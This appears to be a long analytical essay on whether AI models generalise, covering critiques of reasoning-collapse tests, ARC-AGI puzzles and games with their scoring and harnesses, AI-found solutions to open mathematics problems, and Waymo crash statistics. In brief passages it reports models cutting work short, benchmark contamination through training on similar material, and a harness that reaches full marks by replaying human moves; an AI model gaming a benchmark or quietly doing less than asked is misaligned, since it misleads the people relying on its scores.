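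Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus. Its clearest point is that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so the models scored zero for failing to do something impossible. Lawsen also noted that the models were told to find the shortest solution to the block puzzle, which is much harder than finding a valid one, although the scoring accepted any valid solution.

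The argument about output length is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 discs takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 discs takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, where the list would take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen argues that the models chose to stop early, and one did write that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't easily explain the results on the checkers puzzle, which takes only 120 moves even with 20 checkers and which the reply doesn't discuss.

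Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows the models knew a method, but they may have remembered it, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses.

Lawsen therefore showed that some of the zeros were meaningless, but not that the whole collapse was an illusion. The models did no better when given an algorithm, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out long procedures as well as finding them. That is a real limitation, but a much narrower one than being unable to generalise. Much newer models still have it. Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 failed Koplow's long calculations without code but solved nearly all of them with it.

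### Missing ability or an obstacle in the test

A model that fails an altered problem may lack the ability the test is meant to measure, or it may have failed for another reason. The most basic control is to check that the problem can be solved, which would have caught the error in the river puzzle. For EsoLang-Bench, one of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems using only the manuals given to the models and a program for running the code.

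Sharma and Chopra also ruled out several other obstacles. The Python scores showed that the problems weren't too hard. The models could reproduce a valid Whitespace program exactly, so the way they split text into tokens didn't cause the failures. Giving the models eight attempts at each problem made little difference, so the failures weren't due to bad luck. These controls were sensible, but ruling out the obstacles a researcher has thought of doesn't prove that an ability is missing. GPT-5.4 solved every Whitespace problem once it could work with files and run its own tests.

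Success after a change to the test needs the same care, because the change may have let the model avoid the difficulty. Lawsen asked for a program instead of thousands of moves, and the models might have memorized the few lines it required. One way to check would be to add an unusual rule to the Tower of Hanoi so that the textbook program no longer worked. Koplow and colleagues' control was more informative because it removed only the ability to run code. In the Brainfuck tests, the helper library instead added one thing that the weaker agents might have lacked.

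Which result matters also depends on how people will use the model. A company that wants an agent to write code in its in-house language should test it with files and an interpreter, because the agent will have them when it does the job. If the model has to follow a long argument that no program can check, its score without tools is the better guide.

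## ARC-AGI: puzzles and games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests in which every problem follows its own rule, so practice on one problem should help little with the next. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in gaining new skills, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. The first two versions consist of grid puzzles, and the third consists of games without instructions. Language models' scores have risen from near zero to nearly perfect on all three, but researchers disagree about how much of this rise reflects a better ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

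### The grid puzzles

In a version 1 or 2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then sees a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the matching second grid. For example, if each second grid keeps only the largest shape from the first and colours it red, the solver should do the same to the new grid. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%.

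Early language models could hardly solve any ARC puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Specialised programs did better. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, another system reached 53.5% by adjusting its weights on each puzzle's examples before answering. o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, later scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test set as 100 private puzzles.

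Version 2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for version 1. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, using a system that ran without internet access. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

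### Signs of contamination

The Foundation keeps its test puzzles private so that models can't memorise the answers. Chollet and colleagues think this is no longer enough, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle may closely resemble something in the training data even though nobody leaked it. They believe something like this has happened with both versions, deliberately or not.

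Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives each grid as rows of digits, and the Foundation's prompt doesn't mention ARC or the colour each digit stands for. Yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits.

This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the test puzzles or close copies of them. The Foundation has published hundreds of practice puzzles with the same colours, so the model could have learned the code from those. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much such familiarity raises scores.

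CompressARC, a small system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, can't have memorised other puzzles because it starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is attempting. Training takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It still solves 20% of a version 1 test set, but only 4% of version 2, so its results don't show how much of the larger models' scores came from practice.

### Games that explain nothing

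Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls environments. The Foundation published 25 as a demonstration. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics by design.

The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't matter. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". An easy first level introduces the game, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

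*ARC-AGI-3* describes a check for keeping the games distinct. The designers asked whether one program could play two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put end to end. If so, the games were probably too similar. For example, if each game needs a 100-line program and the two programs share 50 lines, a program for both takes 150 lines. That is only 25% shorter than 200 lines, so the pair passes.

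The check is more lenient than it sounds. If the shortest programs for the two games have lengths $A$ and $B$, and the shortest program for both has length $C$, the pair fails when

$$C\le\tfrac12(A+B)$$

But a program that plays both games also plays each of them, so $C$ can't be less than either $A$ or $B$. The pair can fail only if all three lengths are equal, meaning one game's program needs no additions to play the other. Real programs are longer than they have to be, so the check may catch a few more pairs. The check rules out near-copies, but making the private games deliberately different from the public ones protects better against practice.

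The designers also ran programs that pressed buttons at random. They required that these programs beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed first levels to be easier. In one game, random play beats the first level once in 355 attempts.

### What the human tests measured

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person came for 90 minutes, had no instructions, and got one attempt at each game they played. The typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

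The Foundation summarises this by saying humans can solve 100% of the games. That is true of people collectively, but eight out of ten might have failed any particular game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score counts actions, because a player who understands a game needs fewer of them than one who tries everything. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the person in the middle as the baseline, or the slower of the two middle people if the number is even. If four people finish in 20, 25, 40 and 60 actions, the baseline is 40. People who gave up don't count. The score for a level is

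$$S=\min\!\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

where $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions the model took. With a baseline of 40, a model that takes 40 actions scores 100% and one that takes 80 scores 25%. The Foundation stops a run when a level has taken five times the baseline, here 200 actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. A level the model doesn't complete scores zero.

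Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose a model completes the first three levels and scores 100%, 25% and 100% on them. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1\times1+2\times0.25+3\times1}{15}=0.30$$

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40%, however few actions the model used. The paper's text caps each level's score at 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. Because each game's score is capped, the difference matters only when a very efficient level makes up for an inefficient one.

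Squaring makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%, which might suggest that it had failed more than a third of the games. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%.

Counting actions also discourages blind search. A program called StochasticGoose won a preview competition in 2025 by learning which actions changed the picture and trying those. Its maker, Dries Smit of the company Tufa Labs, told the podcaster Tim Scarfe that the approach collapsed once the organisers scored efficiency. However, the score counts only moves, so a model can reason between them for any length of time without penalty.

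### From below 1% to 100%

The best of the leading models at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so models rarely finished even the first levels at close to a human pace. The table shows how scores on the games reserved for commercial models changed during 2026. The Standard harness is the Foundation's minimal set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations.

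| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

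The score for Opus 4.8 comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The Foundation's results page also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It doesn't list the harness, but its figures for Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those from the Provider Adapter, so the Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores probably come from it too.

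High scores on the grid puzzles did not reliably predict high scores on the games. GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on version 2, which uses the puzzles, when it scored 7.8% on version 3, which uses the games. The gap was still there in November, when Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3. Contamination of version 2 could explain some of the gap, but so could the number of moves a game takes and the need to remember what earlier moves revealed.

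ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected a model that could solve the games to still need much more exploration than a person, and it acknowledges that this was wrong.

The comparison probably favors Astra somewhat. The Foundation paid its testers a fixed fee plus five dollars for each game they solved, so they had no financial reason to save moves, and an extra click takes little effort. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the Foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra learns the games more efficiently than people do by the Foundation's measure, but that measure doesn't include money or thinking time.

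### Wrong theories and useful notes

The low scores in spring 2026 didn't show what the models were getting wrong, so the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 recorded games together with the models' reasoning in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Staff wrote down the right strategy for each game, coding agents looked for where a model departed from it, and a person checked the findings.

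In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a picture. Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two facts into a strategy for copying the picture. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply.

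Winning a level could reinforce a mistaken idea of the rules. In the game ka59, Opus beat the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking the targets and never recovered. If only first levels had counted, Opus would have appeared to understand the game.

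The two models also failed differently. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In a game about mirror images, it described the reflection correctly but then considered Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as other possibilities. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so the Foundation got its explanations from a special mode, and they may not match what the model did during the test.

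Astra's notes are far more orderly. For a game with rotating and extending parts, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving the parts of colours 8 and 10 in sequence. Another note lists the cell to click for each operation, and another gives the turn number, the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. ARC Prize describes these notes as a compact symbolic world model. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had already taken a similar approach, translating games into algebra and working out equations for reflections.

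When Astra had a place to run code, it wrote programs to help it through a maze with guards. The first found routes, and later ones handled combat and predicted the guards' patrols. Another compared Astra's predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had no such check when it carried its teleporting theory into the second level.

The notes alone don't prove that Astra relies on a world model, since it could write down a rule and choose its moves in some other way. The small number of actions it takes strengthens the evidence, because that would be hard to achieve without predicting what each action will do. Astra gets its best scores under the Provider Adapter, where much of its reasoning stays hidden, so outsiders can't tell whether it thinks in the same notation there.

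These results are also relevant to whether a frozen model can be an agent. The same key may turn a container in one game and move a character in another. A model that plays both well has changed its policy because its actions had different effects, which is what *Discovering Agents* requires of an agent. The Foundation goes further and lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests. That seems too generous, because the model only has to discover a goal that the designers set.

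### What a harness contributes

The Foundation kept harnesses out of its official scores at launch because they can contain people's solutions. To show this, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It wanted to test models as it had tested people, without preparation.

Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. They developed it on three public games, and the Foundation then tested it on the rest. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

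*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that models can perceive the games well enough, and that success on games a harness was built for doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. Fox and colleagues had worked with three other games, so TR87 and BP35 were both unfamiliar, and their harness succeeded on one and failed on the other.

OpenAI raised a different objection in July. Its models normally keep their private reasoning during a task, but the official set-up deleted it after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and its own short notes. The set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a picture of the grid takes 4,096 characters, so Sol could look back at 42 pictures at most.

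OpenAI changed two settings. One retains the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but the settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI already used both in its products. People who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the change arguably made the comparison with them fairer.

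Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he said general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but harnesses made for the benchmark were not. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought it tolerable as long as they reported the settings and the cost. Since September, the Foundation has reported results under both harnesses.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score. The article's title is therefore too strong, because the change of harness explains Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% but not its lead over Sol under the same harness.

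Retained reasoning may not fully explain why the Provider Adapter helps. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% under the Standard harness and 96.7% under the adapter. A model that does little hidden reasoning has little to retain, so the handling of long conversations probably matters a great deal. Neither OpenAI nor the Foundation has published scores for each feature separately.

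A harness can also give a model a method for playing, as Schema does, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema makes the model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official set-up and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. A combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99% with Schema. The researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises these figures somewhat. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another harness at 100%.

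Anyone can study the public games, so such scores are weak evidence of how models handle unfamiliar ones. They do show that the models could carry out a good method months before they scored well in the official test. The models had apparently done poorly there because they lacked the method, the memory to use it, or both. Astra writes rules and checks predictions without Schema's instructions, so part of what people once put into a harness now seems to come with the model. The Foundation had predicted this in its launch paper, citing written step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique and became part of OpenAI's models.

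More human guidance can make a model play worse. In June 2026, Tufa Labs won an interim prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that the model did worse with hand-made tools than when it could improvise.

Entries in the Foundation's competition must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Its agents try short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The system doesn't train any weights on the test games, so what an agent learns about a game is in its files and context. Frieder attributes the score to many design choices rather than any one component. Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%, according to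 Faisal. People designed these systems for this benchmark, so the scores reflect the designers' ingenuity as well as the models' abilities, but simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the games are hidden.

### Whether reasoning is tied to knowledge

In January 2026, before the release of version 3, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI systems could reliably automate a task if their training data covered the subject well and the task provided a way to check answers. They cited successes in competitive mathematics and programming, which meet both conditions. They wrote that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. The launch paper for version 3 repeated the argument, and the first results seemed to support it, since models that won medals in mathematics could barely finish a simple game.

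The later results count against the part about knowledge. The designers kept factual and cultural knowledge out of the games and gave the private ones new mechanics, yet several models now solve nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also almost tripled when it was allowed to keep its own reasoning. Its knowledge hadn't changed, so missing knowledge can't have been the main reason for the part of its failure that this fixed.

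Chollet and colleagues could reply that companies have since trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The launch paper warned of this, and outsiders can't check because the companies don't publish their training data. Commercial models have also been playing the 55 semi-private games through the companies' own servers, which carries some risk of a leak. Training on similar games would make the scores weaker evidence of general ability. But if the claim is to remain testable, "knowledge" can't include every general skill in exploring a game and testing ideas about it. People also bring such skills to the test centre, many of them from years of playing video games.

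The part about feedback has held up better, mainly because the games don't test it. A model isn't told its score or rewarded for partial progress, but it sees the effect of each action at once, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. It also learns for certain when it has completed a level, so it can check any idea about the rules by trying it. Faisal reports that the Foundation now compares the skills needed for the games with those behind recent mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Mathematical results can also be checked exactly, so these successes don't show how models would do where nobody can be certain whether an answer is right.

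### Marcus's reservations

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, so Astra's notes pleased him. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published the same day as ARC Prize's report, he calls the system impressive and says it vindicates his view. But he doubts that success on ARC-AGI proves general intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that it does.

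Marcus's main question is how robust the ability to build such models is. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that little is known about how the system works, and that enthusiasts had early access while sceptics did not. He called his assessment very tentative, and later results support some of his doubts more than others. Models from Google and Anthropic soon reached similar scores, so the result wasn't unique to one company's system. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on the games, often failed in Artificial Analysis' test with a simulated robot. That test involves vision and movement as well as reasoning, so the failures may not come from the weakness Marcus has in mind.

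A more direct test would change a game after a model had learned it. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules. Later levels add mechanics, but a key that has worked reliably doesn't start doing the opposite. Swapping what two keys do halfway through a level, much as Ashby reversed a connection in his homeostat, would show whether a model detects that its notes are now wrong and how many moves it takes to correct them. ARC-AGI-4, which the Foundation plans to release in early 2027, will instead test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas.

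## Unfamiliar problems met in real use

Open problems in mathematics have no known solution, unlike the ARC-AGI games, whose designers know how to win them. A model therefore can't have memorised the answer to an open problem unless it sits unnoticed in an old paper, which is unlikely if specialists have worked on the problem for decades. This makes an open problem a good test of whether a model can produce something new, until someone publishes the solution and later models train on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of such problems, chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution.

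AI models solved many open problems in 2026. Three of them show what the models contributed and what people still did.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Suppose neighbouring points are $1/\sqrt{65}$ apart. Two points are then one unit apart if one is 8 steps across and 1 step up from the other, or 7 across and 4 up, because $8^2+1^2$ and $7^2+4^2$ both equal 65. Counting all directions, each point well inside the grid has 16 partners, so a very large grid has nearly $8n$ pairs. By choosing better numbers than 65 as the grid grows, one can reach

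$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so in any arrangement.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement of $n$ points has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. For a million points, $n^{0.014}$ is only about 1.2, so the result is about how the number of pairs grows when $n$ becomes very large.

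The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of richer number systems and used a region of the same size in each. Describing a member takes more and more whole numbers as the sequence goes on, but the members can still be plotted in the plane. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Sawin explains why people had missed this. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one such system and use larger and larger regions of it. That gives Erdős's old figure whichever system one picks, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them.

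OpenAI staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and ran the model on them. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument, simplified it and made it somewhat more general.

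One of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking. But most people thought Erdős was right, so the experts had no particular reason to look, while the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to prove him wrong. Wood may be somewhat too confident, because another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited complexity. He had thought of letting the complexity grow, but this often fails and is hard to keep track of.

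### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture held that distant inputs must then give different outputs too, so that the map can be run backwards.

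In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With $u=1+xy$ and $v=4+3xy$, it is

$$F(x,y,z)=\bigl(u^3z+y^2uv,\;\; y+3xu^2z+3xy^2v,\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\bigr)$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, no two inputs would share an output. But the inputs $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ and $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2)$ both give $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. For the second input, $u=v=-\tfrac12$ and the first entry is $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$.

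Checking the map takes minutes, but finding it by blind search would have been nearly hopeless. The determinant of a map like this could contain 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. Only 360 coefficients can be adjusted to achieve this, 120 in each of the map's three polynomials.

How the people and the model divided the work is less clear. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. They confirmed the result with a proof-checking program. The model hadn't been taught the answer. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery and being told that nobody had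 found a counterexample.

### The cheapest way to connect a network

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. An obvious method is to sort the links from lowest to highest weight and take each one unless it closes a loop, but the time needed to sort a long list grows faster than the number of links.

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe how close people had come to a linear-time method. Karger, Klein and Tarjan found one in 1995, but it relies on random choices. Chazelle's 2000 method works without them and takes time proportional to $m\,\alpha(m,n)$ for $m$ links and $n$ points, where $\alpha$ stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved it the best possible, although they couldn't determine how long it takes.

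On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. If the new algorithm works only by comparing edge weights, as Pettie and Ramachandran's earlier one does, it implies that the earlier one also runs in linear time.

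The result has little practical value because $\alpha$ was already so small, but researchers took it up quickly. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cited it before the end of the month. That paper also acknowledges help from AI models.

In all three cases, people told the model exactly what problem to solve, unlike in an ARC-AGI-3 game. No programmer wrote the steps of the solution, and in two cases the researchers credit the main ideas to the model.

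### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

The first two results are counterexamples. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, was relieved to learn that the first was one. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof of Erdős's conjecture seemed to need a major new idea.

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a result as roughly $2^k+t$, where $k$ is the number of bits of hints an expert would need to reconstruct the argument and $t$ is the time the expert would then take. The first term is $2^k$ because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of them, which means 1,024 sequences for 10 bits and over a million for 20. The hint "look for a counterexample" might take a single bit, although Gowers would count it as more because it is surprising. He guesses that the unit distance result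 needed fairly few hints, since many of the ideas were already in the literature.

Later results don't support the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four.

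A problem that is mentioned often is prominent but not necessarily hard, and people reached some of the results in the wave with heavy AI assistance. The count therefore doesn't measure what models can do alone, but the jump is far too large to be a coincidence. It also doesn't fully answer Gowers, because a proof can depend on a short sequence of hints just as a counterexample can.

OpenAI's October release of 372 results on open problems is more informative about models working alone. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to the company, almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

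### A new answer in a well-covered field

Announcements of solved problems usually leave out the failures. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Daniel Litt, also one of the nine, adds that the best results by AI working alone have come from running models through whole lists of problems. A model that solves one open problem in a hundred will solve about 40 from a list of 4,000, and anyone who sees only those 40 may think it rarely fails.

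The October release is unusual because the number of attempts is known. The model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on about 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, 63% of those results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried. That is still a very high rate for problems that nobody had solved. But OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can learn little about what went wrong on the rest.

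Mathematics is also unusually well covered in training data. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas in the unit distance argument to earlier papers on number theory. OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found a trick from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

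Because these solutions reuse old ideas, they resemble the chains of familiar steps for which theorists can prove guarantees. We therefore can't tell from these successes whether Chollet and colleagues were right that AI reasoning depends on how well the training data covers a subject. The solutions are no less new for reusing old ideas, since human mathematicians do the same, and Sauer calls these solutions deeply creative.

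A third advantage is that proofs can be checked. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. These errors did little harm because mathematicians could find them before anyone relied on the results. A model's recommendation for a medical treatment or a change in the law may be just as inventive, but no program can confirm that the recommendation is right.

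The three solutions are strong evidence that models can find answers people have not already worked out in a field that the training data covers densely and where the models can test their ideas. They are much weaker evidence about how models would perform in a new domain with little data and no way to check a decision before acting on it.

### A good average and a closed freeway

Driverless cars regularly have to act in unfamiliar situations. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports figures published by Waymo, the largest operator of robotaxis in the United States, for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to the company, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

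The insurance industry's research institute also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco.

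On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

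Both the good average and the ban can be justified. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo bases its 82% figure on 841 fewer injury crashes than expected. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 185, or 0.68 per million miles.

A serious weakness in a rare situation barely changes an average over all miles. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involved a freeway closure, and the cars were 100 times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere. They would drive about 27,000 such miles at 68 crashes per million miles, which would add roughly two crashes to the total. The reduction would still round to 82%.

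This average probably contains few freeway miles. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, notes that the company allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 areas and began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025. The average also counts injuries, so a car that enters a closure without hurting anyone doesn't affect it. Such entries still matter because they could have been dangerous. Even if each entry had a 50% chance of injuring someone, three separate entries would all end without injury one time in eight.

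Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises two further problems with the average. Waymo keeps changing its software, and many of the miles were driven with versions it no longer uses. Remote staff also help when a car gets into difficulty, so the record partly reflects the staff's skill.

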